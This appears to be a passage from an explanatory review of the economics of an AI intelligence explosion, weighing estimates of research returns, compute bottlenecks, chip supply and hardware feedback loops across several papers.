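### The case for diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares research effort with its results in several industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace between 1971 and 2014 by spending far more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold.

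Thorstad uses this result and similar ones from other fields in his case against an intelligence explosion. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research in the United States led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

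Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are deeper and warier. AI might avoid one cause of falling productivity, since it can master a large body of knowledge more easily than people can. But he argues that most of the difficulty comes from the remaining problems being harder, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it.

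This shows that β is probably above zero for AI research too, but acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ. In chip research, β was above zero but still much smaller than λ. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, which makes r about 5. If each doubling of transistor numbers had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the fall in productivity. Companies had to pay for more researchers because denser chips did not produce them, whereas more efficient AI does add researchers, at least once it can do the work.

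*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the same point with imaginary AIs that write research papers. The AIs spend two months writing their first two papers, which double their efficiency and therefore the number of AIs. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers, they take about six weeks and five weeks. Later papers improve efficiency less in both cases, but progress slows only in the first.

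Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. His objection is strongest against the assumption that r stays constant while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. If good ideas become scarce, β rises, r eventually falls below 1, and the acceleration ends.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's example of Turing, whose modest advantage over other people supposedly led to a far better design. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is poor evidence about the hundredth generation of AI. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer, so the example concerns skill at design, not intelligence. Estimates of r are also poor evidence about distant generations, since they come from a decade or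 so of progress.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Superintelligence*, using a formula that resembles Jones's. The rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard AI is to improve. One of Bostrom's several reasons to expect low recalcitrance was that an AI trained on a small collection of text could improve by absorbing the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are possible but sees no reason why they should continue for long, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it.

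Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but he thinks few people would say computers were 33 million times as intelligent in 2022 as in 1972. This is a problem for models that treat intelligence as proportional to computing power, but less so for Jones's model, in which better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers without making any of them smarter.

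### Estimates of the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, both measured in doublings. If efficiency triples in a year, it doubles 1.6 times. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, which is 1.2 doublings, so r would be 1.3. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, which would raise r to 5.3.

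Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain why such choices are hard to avoid. Progress in chess programs might depend on the few people who work on the leading ones, or on everyone who writes game-playing software. In a new field, the smaller group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Researchers in neighbouring fields and the growing supply of computers for experiments also contribute.

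Better statistical methods can't make up for poorly chosen data. Erdil and colleagues developed methods that allow for small samples and sudden jumps, such as when the chess program Stockfish adopted neural networks in 2020. Yet they often found that no measure of research effort fitted the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect.

Most published estimates are nevertheless above 1. They come from Erdil and colleagues, Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

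| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Jones's model fitted to software efficiency |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Training efficiency compared with the number of researchers |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Efficiency in the use of training data |
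| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Efficiency of the software |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 | – | Efficiency of the software |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 | Doubling times of efficiency compared with growth in research effort |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Judgement based on computer vision |
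| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Efficiency compared with research inputs |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Efficiency compared with research inputs |

These nine pieces of evidence are not all independent, because Eth and Davidson, and Davidson and Houlden, rely heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for language models is the most relevant and the only one whose whole range lies above 1. But Ho and Whitfill themselves think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

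Eth and Davidson point out another problem with the computer vision estimate: it measures training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses. They still expect r to be above 1, partly because developers can use the compute they save in training to make larger and more capable models. If better models do more research per unit of compute, counting only efficiency gains understates r.

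The ranges in the table mostly reflect statistical noise, so the real uncertainty is wider. A LessWrong reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that its formal presentation would make people mistake crude guesses for evidence, which is a fair concern about the whole table. The estimates make it hard to dismiss acceleration on the grounds that ideas get harder to find, but they are too weak to show that r is above 1 for AI research.

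### A threshold in points of capability

Jones's model with AI labour assumes that AI has taken over the research. While people still do much of it, a doubling of efficiency less than doubles research output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for this by dividing the feedback loop into three elasticities:

- the returns to research, r, which show how much efficiency grows for each one per cent rise in research effort
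- the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes one per cent more capable
- the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become one per cent more efficient.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the three numbers is more than 1. The paper estimates the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

With capability measured as e^ECI, this gives the threshold of about 15 per cent more research productivity per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

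At the paper's rough estimate of 9 per cent, the three elasticities multiply to a little under 0.6. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would therefore raise research output by about half, but output would have to double for progress to continue at the same pace.

The estimate of r comes from dividing a threefold annual gain in efficiency by a threefold annual rise in research inputs. The figure for inputs is a rounded combination of growth in staff and in the number of chips, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between the two. It leaves out the rapid growth in compute used to run AI coding agents, on the assumption that this was still a small part of research spending. If it was a larger part, research inputs grew more than threefold a year and r was lower, unless efficiency also grew faster.

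The conclusion is sensitive to the value of r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent per ECI point, slightly below the paper's estimate of the current value. With an r of 0.8, it rises to 19 per cent. So while r is this uncertain, even a perfect measurement of researcher productivity would not show whether AI has passed the threshold.

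### How much more productive has AI made researchers?

The 9 per cent figure is calculated by spreading a fourfold gain over 16 ECI points, on the assumption that AI gave Anthropic's engineers no help in February 2025. That assumption is reasonable, because AI slowed down experienced programmers in a trial METR ran in early 2025. METR asked 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks from their own software projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

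The fourfold gain is an estimate by Anthropic's own staff, from the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. METR's survey of technical workers, published the following month, found gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. People are poor judges of their own speed, and the two surveys asked different groups, so neither estimate is reliable. But METR's lower figures would put AI much further below the threshold.

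Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The count is objective, but it measures code rather than useful research, which probably grew by less. AI tends to make code easier to produce, so a company may accept longer programs or build tools that it wouldn't have bothered with before.

Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs chips. A 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same one-third share in producing research, making it four times as productive raises research output only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per ECI point.

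A different calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does not use surveys. One ECI point is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute, so the effect of an extra point depends on how much AI labour contributes to research. If companies spend their money sensibly, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers roughly indicates that contribution. If that share is a tenth, an extra ECI point would raise research output by about 1.5 to 3 per cent. For a 15 per cent rise, the share would have to be at least half. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share.

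Anthropic compared decisions about AI research made by Claude alone with those made by its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. According to company reports, AI working alone has also beaten people on well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but it often fails at complex debugging.

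In July 2026, METR published a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Each one per cent of extra speed had cost about $2,500 in labour when humans did the work. The agents found their first improvements for far less, but they stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to have run out of easy ideas and failed to find harder ones. This supports the view that a company can't yet buy much more research by running more agents, though the curve of the agents' progress against spending comes from a single run.

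These figures suggest that 9 per cent is too high as an average for the period, though they provide less evidence about the latest models.

### Two conditions instead of one

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops the assumption in Jones's model that enough less able researchers can replace an able one. Its own model divides research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress: capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on them per unit of compute. The model also counts better quality as efficiency, so it treats an AI that does a task very well as equivalent to one that does it adequately with less compute.

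Extra work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. If AI becomes almost free but can do only some of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and how much they can do limits total research output. The table shows this limit as a multiple of what the same people could produce without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if tasks partly substitute for one another | Ceiling if they can't |
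|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 134,000 | 100 |

The middle column uses the paper's main assumption, an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The last column matches Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm gets at most ten times faster. Making AI cheaper therefore can't prevent a stall on its own. AI must also take over more and more of the remaining tasks to keep raising the limit.

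AI taking over tasks is not enough either, because research output cannot exceed the combined work of the people and the AI researchers that the chips can run. The model has a separate r for each of the two kinds of progress, and an intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1.

### How the paper measures the two returns

The paper divides the logarithm of growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold a year), which gives 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the factor of 2 needed for each improvement to yield enough research to produce the next.

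This result depends on how the paper averages its sources. It gives half the weight to the falling price of running models at a fixed test score and a sixth to each of three other estimates. One of those three counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and its growth rate is about a tenth of the others'. Leaving it out would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.26. But the price data cover only a few models over about a year and a half, and the staff figures cover a different period.

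Measuring automation is harder because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. The paper instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so the share of work AI can do depends on how much of it consists of short tasks.

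The paper estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, based on the lengths of 96 tasks that people completed for METR. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce that to 20 per cent and a second to 8 per cent. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The paper counts only the 46 per cent of that growth that it attributes to better software, because a software intelligence explosion can't rely on more chips. That gives a return for capability of 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

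The long tasks matter most for this calculation, and METR has few of them. Only 15 of its 96 tasks take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. If the paper fits the curve to tasks of more than an hour as well, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the return falls to about 1.4. It falls to about the same level if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. With both changes, it falls to 0.5.

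METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. The time horizon requires success only half the time, and a company could hardly hand over all its four-hour tasks to an AI that fails at half of them. These limitations matter less if reliable performance improves at the same rate, because the return depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on its length. But they would matter a great deal if some research tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

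### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

To allow for uncertainty, the paper uses 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs. In 95 per cent of them, the return for efficiency was between 0.45 and 2.52, and in 95 per cent the return for capability was between 0.60 and 8.22.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an intelligence explosion) | 49% |
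| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49 per cent in the first row is a share of simulations, and the paper warns against reading it as the chance of an intelligence explosion. The simulations draw values from ranges that cover the published estimates, but those ranges don't show how likely each value is. Another researcher could reasonably weight the sources differently and get a very different share. The data also come from past AI development, when people did most of the research, and every simulation assumes that the model is correct.

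The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, more than the five other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency also had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases, so it is the more likely obstacle. Better figures from AI companies on how quickly their models are getting cheaper to run would therefore help answer the question more than further work on time horizons.

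The model leaves out two things that could change the answer in opposite directions. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but doesn't let a shortage of compute for training or experiments limit progress, so an intelligence explosion may be harder than it suggests. It also treats better-than-human judgement only as a gain in efficiency, although an AI that could reliably pick the best line of research might speed up progress in ways that cheaper labour can't.

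### Why the two verdicts differ

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds that the feedback loop between AI and research has only about 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the loop is almost exactly at the threshold. Their data on algorithms hardly differ. The ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research inputs is 1 in the first paper and 1.07 in the second.

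The two papers differ in how much of the research they assume AI does. The first estimates how strongly research responded to better AI while people still did much of the work. The second works out what eventually happens if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate, until people's share becomes very small. Their results are compatible because a loop can be too weak today and still pass the threshold later. The first paper is better evidence about 2026, while the second is more relevant to a future in which AI does nearly all the research. However, the second relies on recent trends continuing far beyond the range of the data.

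The return is so close to 1 that small changes in method can change the conclusion. The second paper counts only staff when it measures research effort. If it also counted the growth in compute for experiments, as Ho and Whitfill do in one of their calculations, research effort would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. The return for efficiency would then fall from 1.07 to 0.8, and the paper's central estimate would be that progress stalls.

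## Can AI research accelerate if the supply of computing power does not?

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will work, so they train a model with it and measure the result. If a company ran a million AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to test their ideas. Careful planning would help them learn more from the available compute, but once every experiment is as informative as possible, progress depends on how many experiments the company can run. As ideas get harder to find, the same number of experiments would bring less progress each year.

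### Substitutes and complements

The strength of this objection depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which cost-minimising companies increase their compute per researcher when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, and complements if it is below 1.

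In the usual formula, E is experimental compute and L is labour, both set to 1 today:

research output = (½·E^q + ½·L^q)^(1/q), where q = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L. The table shows a company's research output, as a multiple of today's, if it adds labour but keeps the same compute.

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
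|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 5,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a software intelligence explosion might end before efficiency had risen tenfold. They used an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calculates that at this elasticity, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many AIs took part. If the growth rate from a given amount of research halves whenever efficiency doubles, then even with six times the research output, efficiency growth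 would fall back to its original rate once efficiency had risen sixfold.

Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight, as the table does. But the weights should roughly match each input's share of research spending, and labour's share is only about a third. If compute gets a weight of two-thirds instead, the limit falls from 32 to 7.6 at an elasticity of 0.83, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at 0.71.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what the elasticity, σ, means for self-improvement once AI can do everything human researchers do. If σ is above 1, acceleration only requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1, so r must exceed 3 if that share is one-third. Ho and Whitfill make this correction and find that it cuts the returns by about two-thirds, to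 below 1. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, research compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, so the elasticity can be estimated from how much more compute the companies used per researcher. If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, companies with an elasticity of 0.5 use about three times as much compute per researcher, and compute takes up a smaller share of their budgets. With an elasticity of 2.58,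 they use about 380 times as much, and its share grows.

Their main estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then repeated the analysis, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher. Yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as if they could not do without the experiments. The new estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

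Random error is unlikely to explain the gap. Even after Whitfill and Wu allow for mistakes in their data, the standard errors are only 0.66 and 0.42, so one estimate is clearly above 1 and the other clearly below it. The results differ because the two versions make different assumptions about what researchers need. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the answer, but it did. However, the first version has better data.

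The data on research compute are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. Their second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, even though that version is meant to measure how much those experiments matter. The staff numbers include people outside research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. All four companies were also rapidly scaling up their training, which makes it hard to isolate their response to prices.

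Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How companies use their research compute

In 2024, final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development. Epoch AI based the total on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents, which included projections for the last quarter, listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. Epoch AI doubled the research figure, assuming that OpenAI was spreading that cost over two years. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately, assuming for GPT-4.5 that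 between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s ran for three to five and a half months.

Denain and Wu note that the other 90 per cent paid for work such as generating synthetic training data, as well as for testing ideas. Still, these figures imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. An error of the same size in every year would not affect their estimates, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio stayed the same.

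The 90 per cent figure can support either side of the argument. OpenAI is unlikely to have spent so much on this work if it could easily have done without it. But because the share is so large, choosing experiments better could save a lot. If AI researchers could get the same information from experiments with half the compute, they would free 45 per cent of the research compute budget, while halving the cost of final runs would free only 5 per cent.

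AI systems that do research now compete with experiments for the same chips. According to OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026), the share of research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it reached 10 per cent. OpenAI's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same period.

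OpenAI cautions that these figures alone do not measure research progress. They do suggest that the company valued extra AI labour more than other uses of those chips, which is some evidence that experiments were not yet the only bottleneck. But if the share keeps rising, fewer chips will be left for experiments, and a shortage becomes more likely.

### Can AI get more out of each experiment?

Davidson accepts that compute may become a bottleneck, but he expects a weaker one than in other industries. Economists' estimates of the elasticity range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. He considers a limit below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, because an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could do more with today's chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, design more informative experiments,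 stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, options that a washing machine factory does not have. Davidson bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

He also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula then double, so research output doubles whatever the elasticity. Acceleration would again require only that r exceed 1.

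This argument fails if researchers need experiments of a certain size relative to the largest training runs, say one per cent. More efficient algorithms make both the experiments and the largest runs more capable, so the number of experiments researchers can run at one per cent of that size stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers could draw conclusions from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total compute over the past ten years. Researchers can therefore run far fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

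The historical argument is weaker for a single company, which can obtain a larger share of the world's chips and keep running as many large experiments as before. Small experiments would underestimate or miss methods that work better at larger scale, which account for much of the past progress in algorithms. Choosing experiments well may be a more reliable way to save compute, and *TasteVal*, which compares AI models with human experts, suggests that the models are quickly getting better at it.

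Davidson's other main objection is that economists' estimates come from situations unlike an intelligence explosion. In their data, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two. According to the formula, doubling labour raises output by 46 per cent if the elasticity is 2 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5, so the two are hard to tell apart in real data. But with a hundred times the labour, output rises thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and only doubles if it is 0.5. The same problem would affect a survey that asked managers about the effect of having twice as many researchers.

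Economists' data also describe additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AIs might reorganise within days or weeks, although they would still have to test whether the new way of working was better.

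He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. With 100 times the labour, research output would be six times today's at the lower value and ten times at the higher. With 10,000 times the labour, it would be 15 times today's at the lower value and 100 times at the higher. He therefore thinks compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well do so later. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, and describes his analysis as rough.

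Even with plenty of compute, a very large number of AI researchers might hinder one another. Epoch AI points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. In standard growth models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. That assumption may be reasonable when going from one thousand researchers to two thousand, but it is much less plausible when going from one billion to two billion.

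### When AI designs and builds the chips

So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could increase the supply of compute. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same factories can then produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also mine the raw materials and build and run new factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

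These loops are slower than the software loop. Training a new model takes about three months. Better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers must adapt their factories and then produce a new stock of chips. Building new factories takes years. AI will probably also take over chip research and production later than software research, because much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice, hardware experiments take place in the physical world, and automating chip production would need advanced robots.

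However, the hardware loops may be stronger. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in operations per dollar. AI can replace only the thinking in this research, which lowers the figure, but Forethought still expects more than one doubling. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, so growth is at least exponential unless raw materials run short. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes growth accelerate. Forethought roughly estimates the chance of acceleration at 50 per cent with the software loop alone, 75 per cent with chip technology added and 90 per cent with chip production as well. These estimates assume that AI has already taken over the work in question and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere.

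*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for any number of feedback loops to sustain acceleration together. The condition depends on how much a one per cent rise in each quantity, such as software efficiency or chip quality, speeds up improvement in that quantity and in all the others. These effects form a matrix, and the loops sustain acceleration if its largest eigenvalue, a measure of their combined strength, is above 1.

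In the simplest case, better software and better chips both increase the AI workforce, which does all the research in both fields. Progress then accelerates when the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, each loop would stall on its own, but together they accelerate. Delays in the chip loop slow the acceleration but don't change this condition.

There is also an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the software loop has a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needs, so the economic loop would have to supply the rest. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the paper's formula implies that each additional ECI point would have to raise spending on compute by about 4 per cent.

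AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, or roughly 8 per cent more revenue per point. If better models caused all of this growth and companies spent the revenue on compute, the combined loops would already be strong enough. But revenue also grows as more customers find uses for existing models, and investors fund most of the companies' spending. One company can also buy more chips without affecting their price much, but the whole industry cannot. The loops might therefore be strong enough for a single successful company but not for AI as a whole.

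Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, growth becomes singular within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and does not predict when that will happen, but it suggests that a little automation elsewhere could then make a large difference.

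### Why steady growth in compute is not enough

Companies keep buying more chips, which calculations with a fixed supply leave out, but exponential growth in compute cannot produce an explosion by itself. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows at a constant rate, it adds the same amount to this sum every year, so the sum can keep rising only if algorithmic efficiency grows at an increasing rate.

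More chips also speed up research on algorithms, but if r is below 1 and the number of chips grows exponentially, efficiency eventually settles into exponential growth too. Suppose that r is 0.6 and the number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If AI labour is the only input to research, efficiency eventually grows about sixfold a year and effective compute 20-fold. If research can grow only as fast as experimental compute, efficiency doubles each year and effective compute grows about sevenfold.

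If r is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips, and buying more only makes the explosion come sooner. If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential with a fixed number of chips, and steady growth in that number makes it accelerate. If r is below 1, the supply of chips can cause an explosion only if its growth rate keeps rising, as it might if AI designed and built the chips.

Near the threshold, the effects of exponential growth would be hard to tell from those of an explosion. If r were 0.9 and AI labour were the only input, algorithms would eventually become 46,000 times as efficient every year with the same supply of chips.

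### How fast can the supply of chips grow?

The total computing power of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The compute used to train notable models has grown faster, at four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. Training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If it grew 4.5-fold a year while the supply kept growing 3.3-fold, a run that used one per cent of the world's AI chips today would need all of them in about 15 years.

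A single company's computing power can grow faster than the total supply if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI also notes that SpaceX rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. Such deals give the renting companies more compute but do not add to the world's supply.

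Money may soon limit the supply of computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending on AI was almost $1 trillion a year and argued that building data centres even faster would require dramatic economic changes. If spending continued to rise 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed $15 trillion after three years, about half of current US GDP.

Electricity is another constraint. Even if chips performed 1.5 times as many operations per unit of electricity each year, growing computing power 3.3-fold a year would take 2.2 times as much electricity each year, or about 50 times as much after five years. New power stations, data centres and chip factories also take time to build, and local opposition can stop them. Such opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth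 $85 billion in total, less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in one year, so the cancellations have probably not slowed the growth of computing power much.

A slowdown in the supply of computing power would matter most if the software loop cannot sustain itself. Suppose spending stopped rising and only better chips increased the supply, by about 1.5-fold a year. With r at 0.6 and AI labour as the only input, effective compute would eventually grow less than threefold a year instead of 20-fold.

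## How fast could self-improvement go, and what would stop it?

In the simplest models, a self-improvement loop strong enough to sustain itself produces infinite progress within a few years. Ord gives a simplified version of one such model, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI works on making computers faster. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AIs take over, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years.

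### Models that reach infinity

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also gave the machines a budget. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Spending adds machines to the community, and a larger community lowers the price of computing power faster. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would double x, the computing power a dollar buys, every four years. If each year's spending could buy AI equal to the whole human community at the starting price, c, the size of the community, becomes infinite in his model after about 4.6 years. This takes 11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth.

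He thought the middle case realistic. He guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would have cost $100 billion in 1985, and that forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million. With a budget of $10 million a year, his equations then reached infinity in 11 years. He took this as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

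The model assumes that faster computers never get harder to design. Correcting this adds little time, because the returns to research, r, have been about 5 for chips. At that value, and without duplicated work, the doublings in Ord's version would take about 4.7 years in total instead of four. The time it takes to build chip factories is a more serious obstacle.

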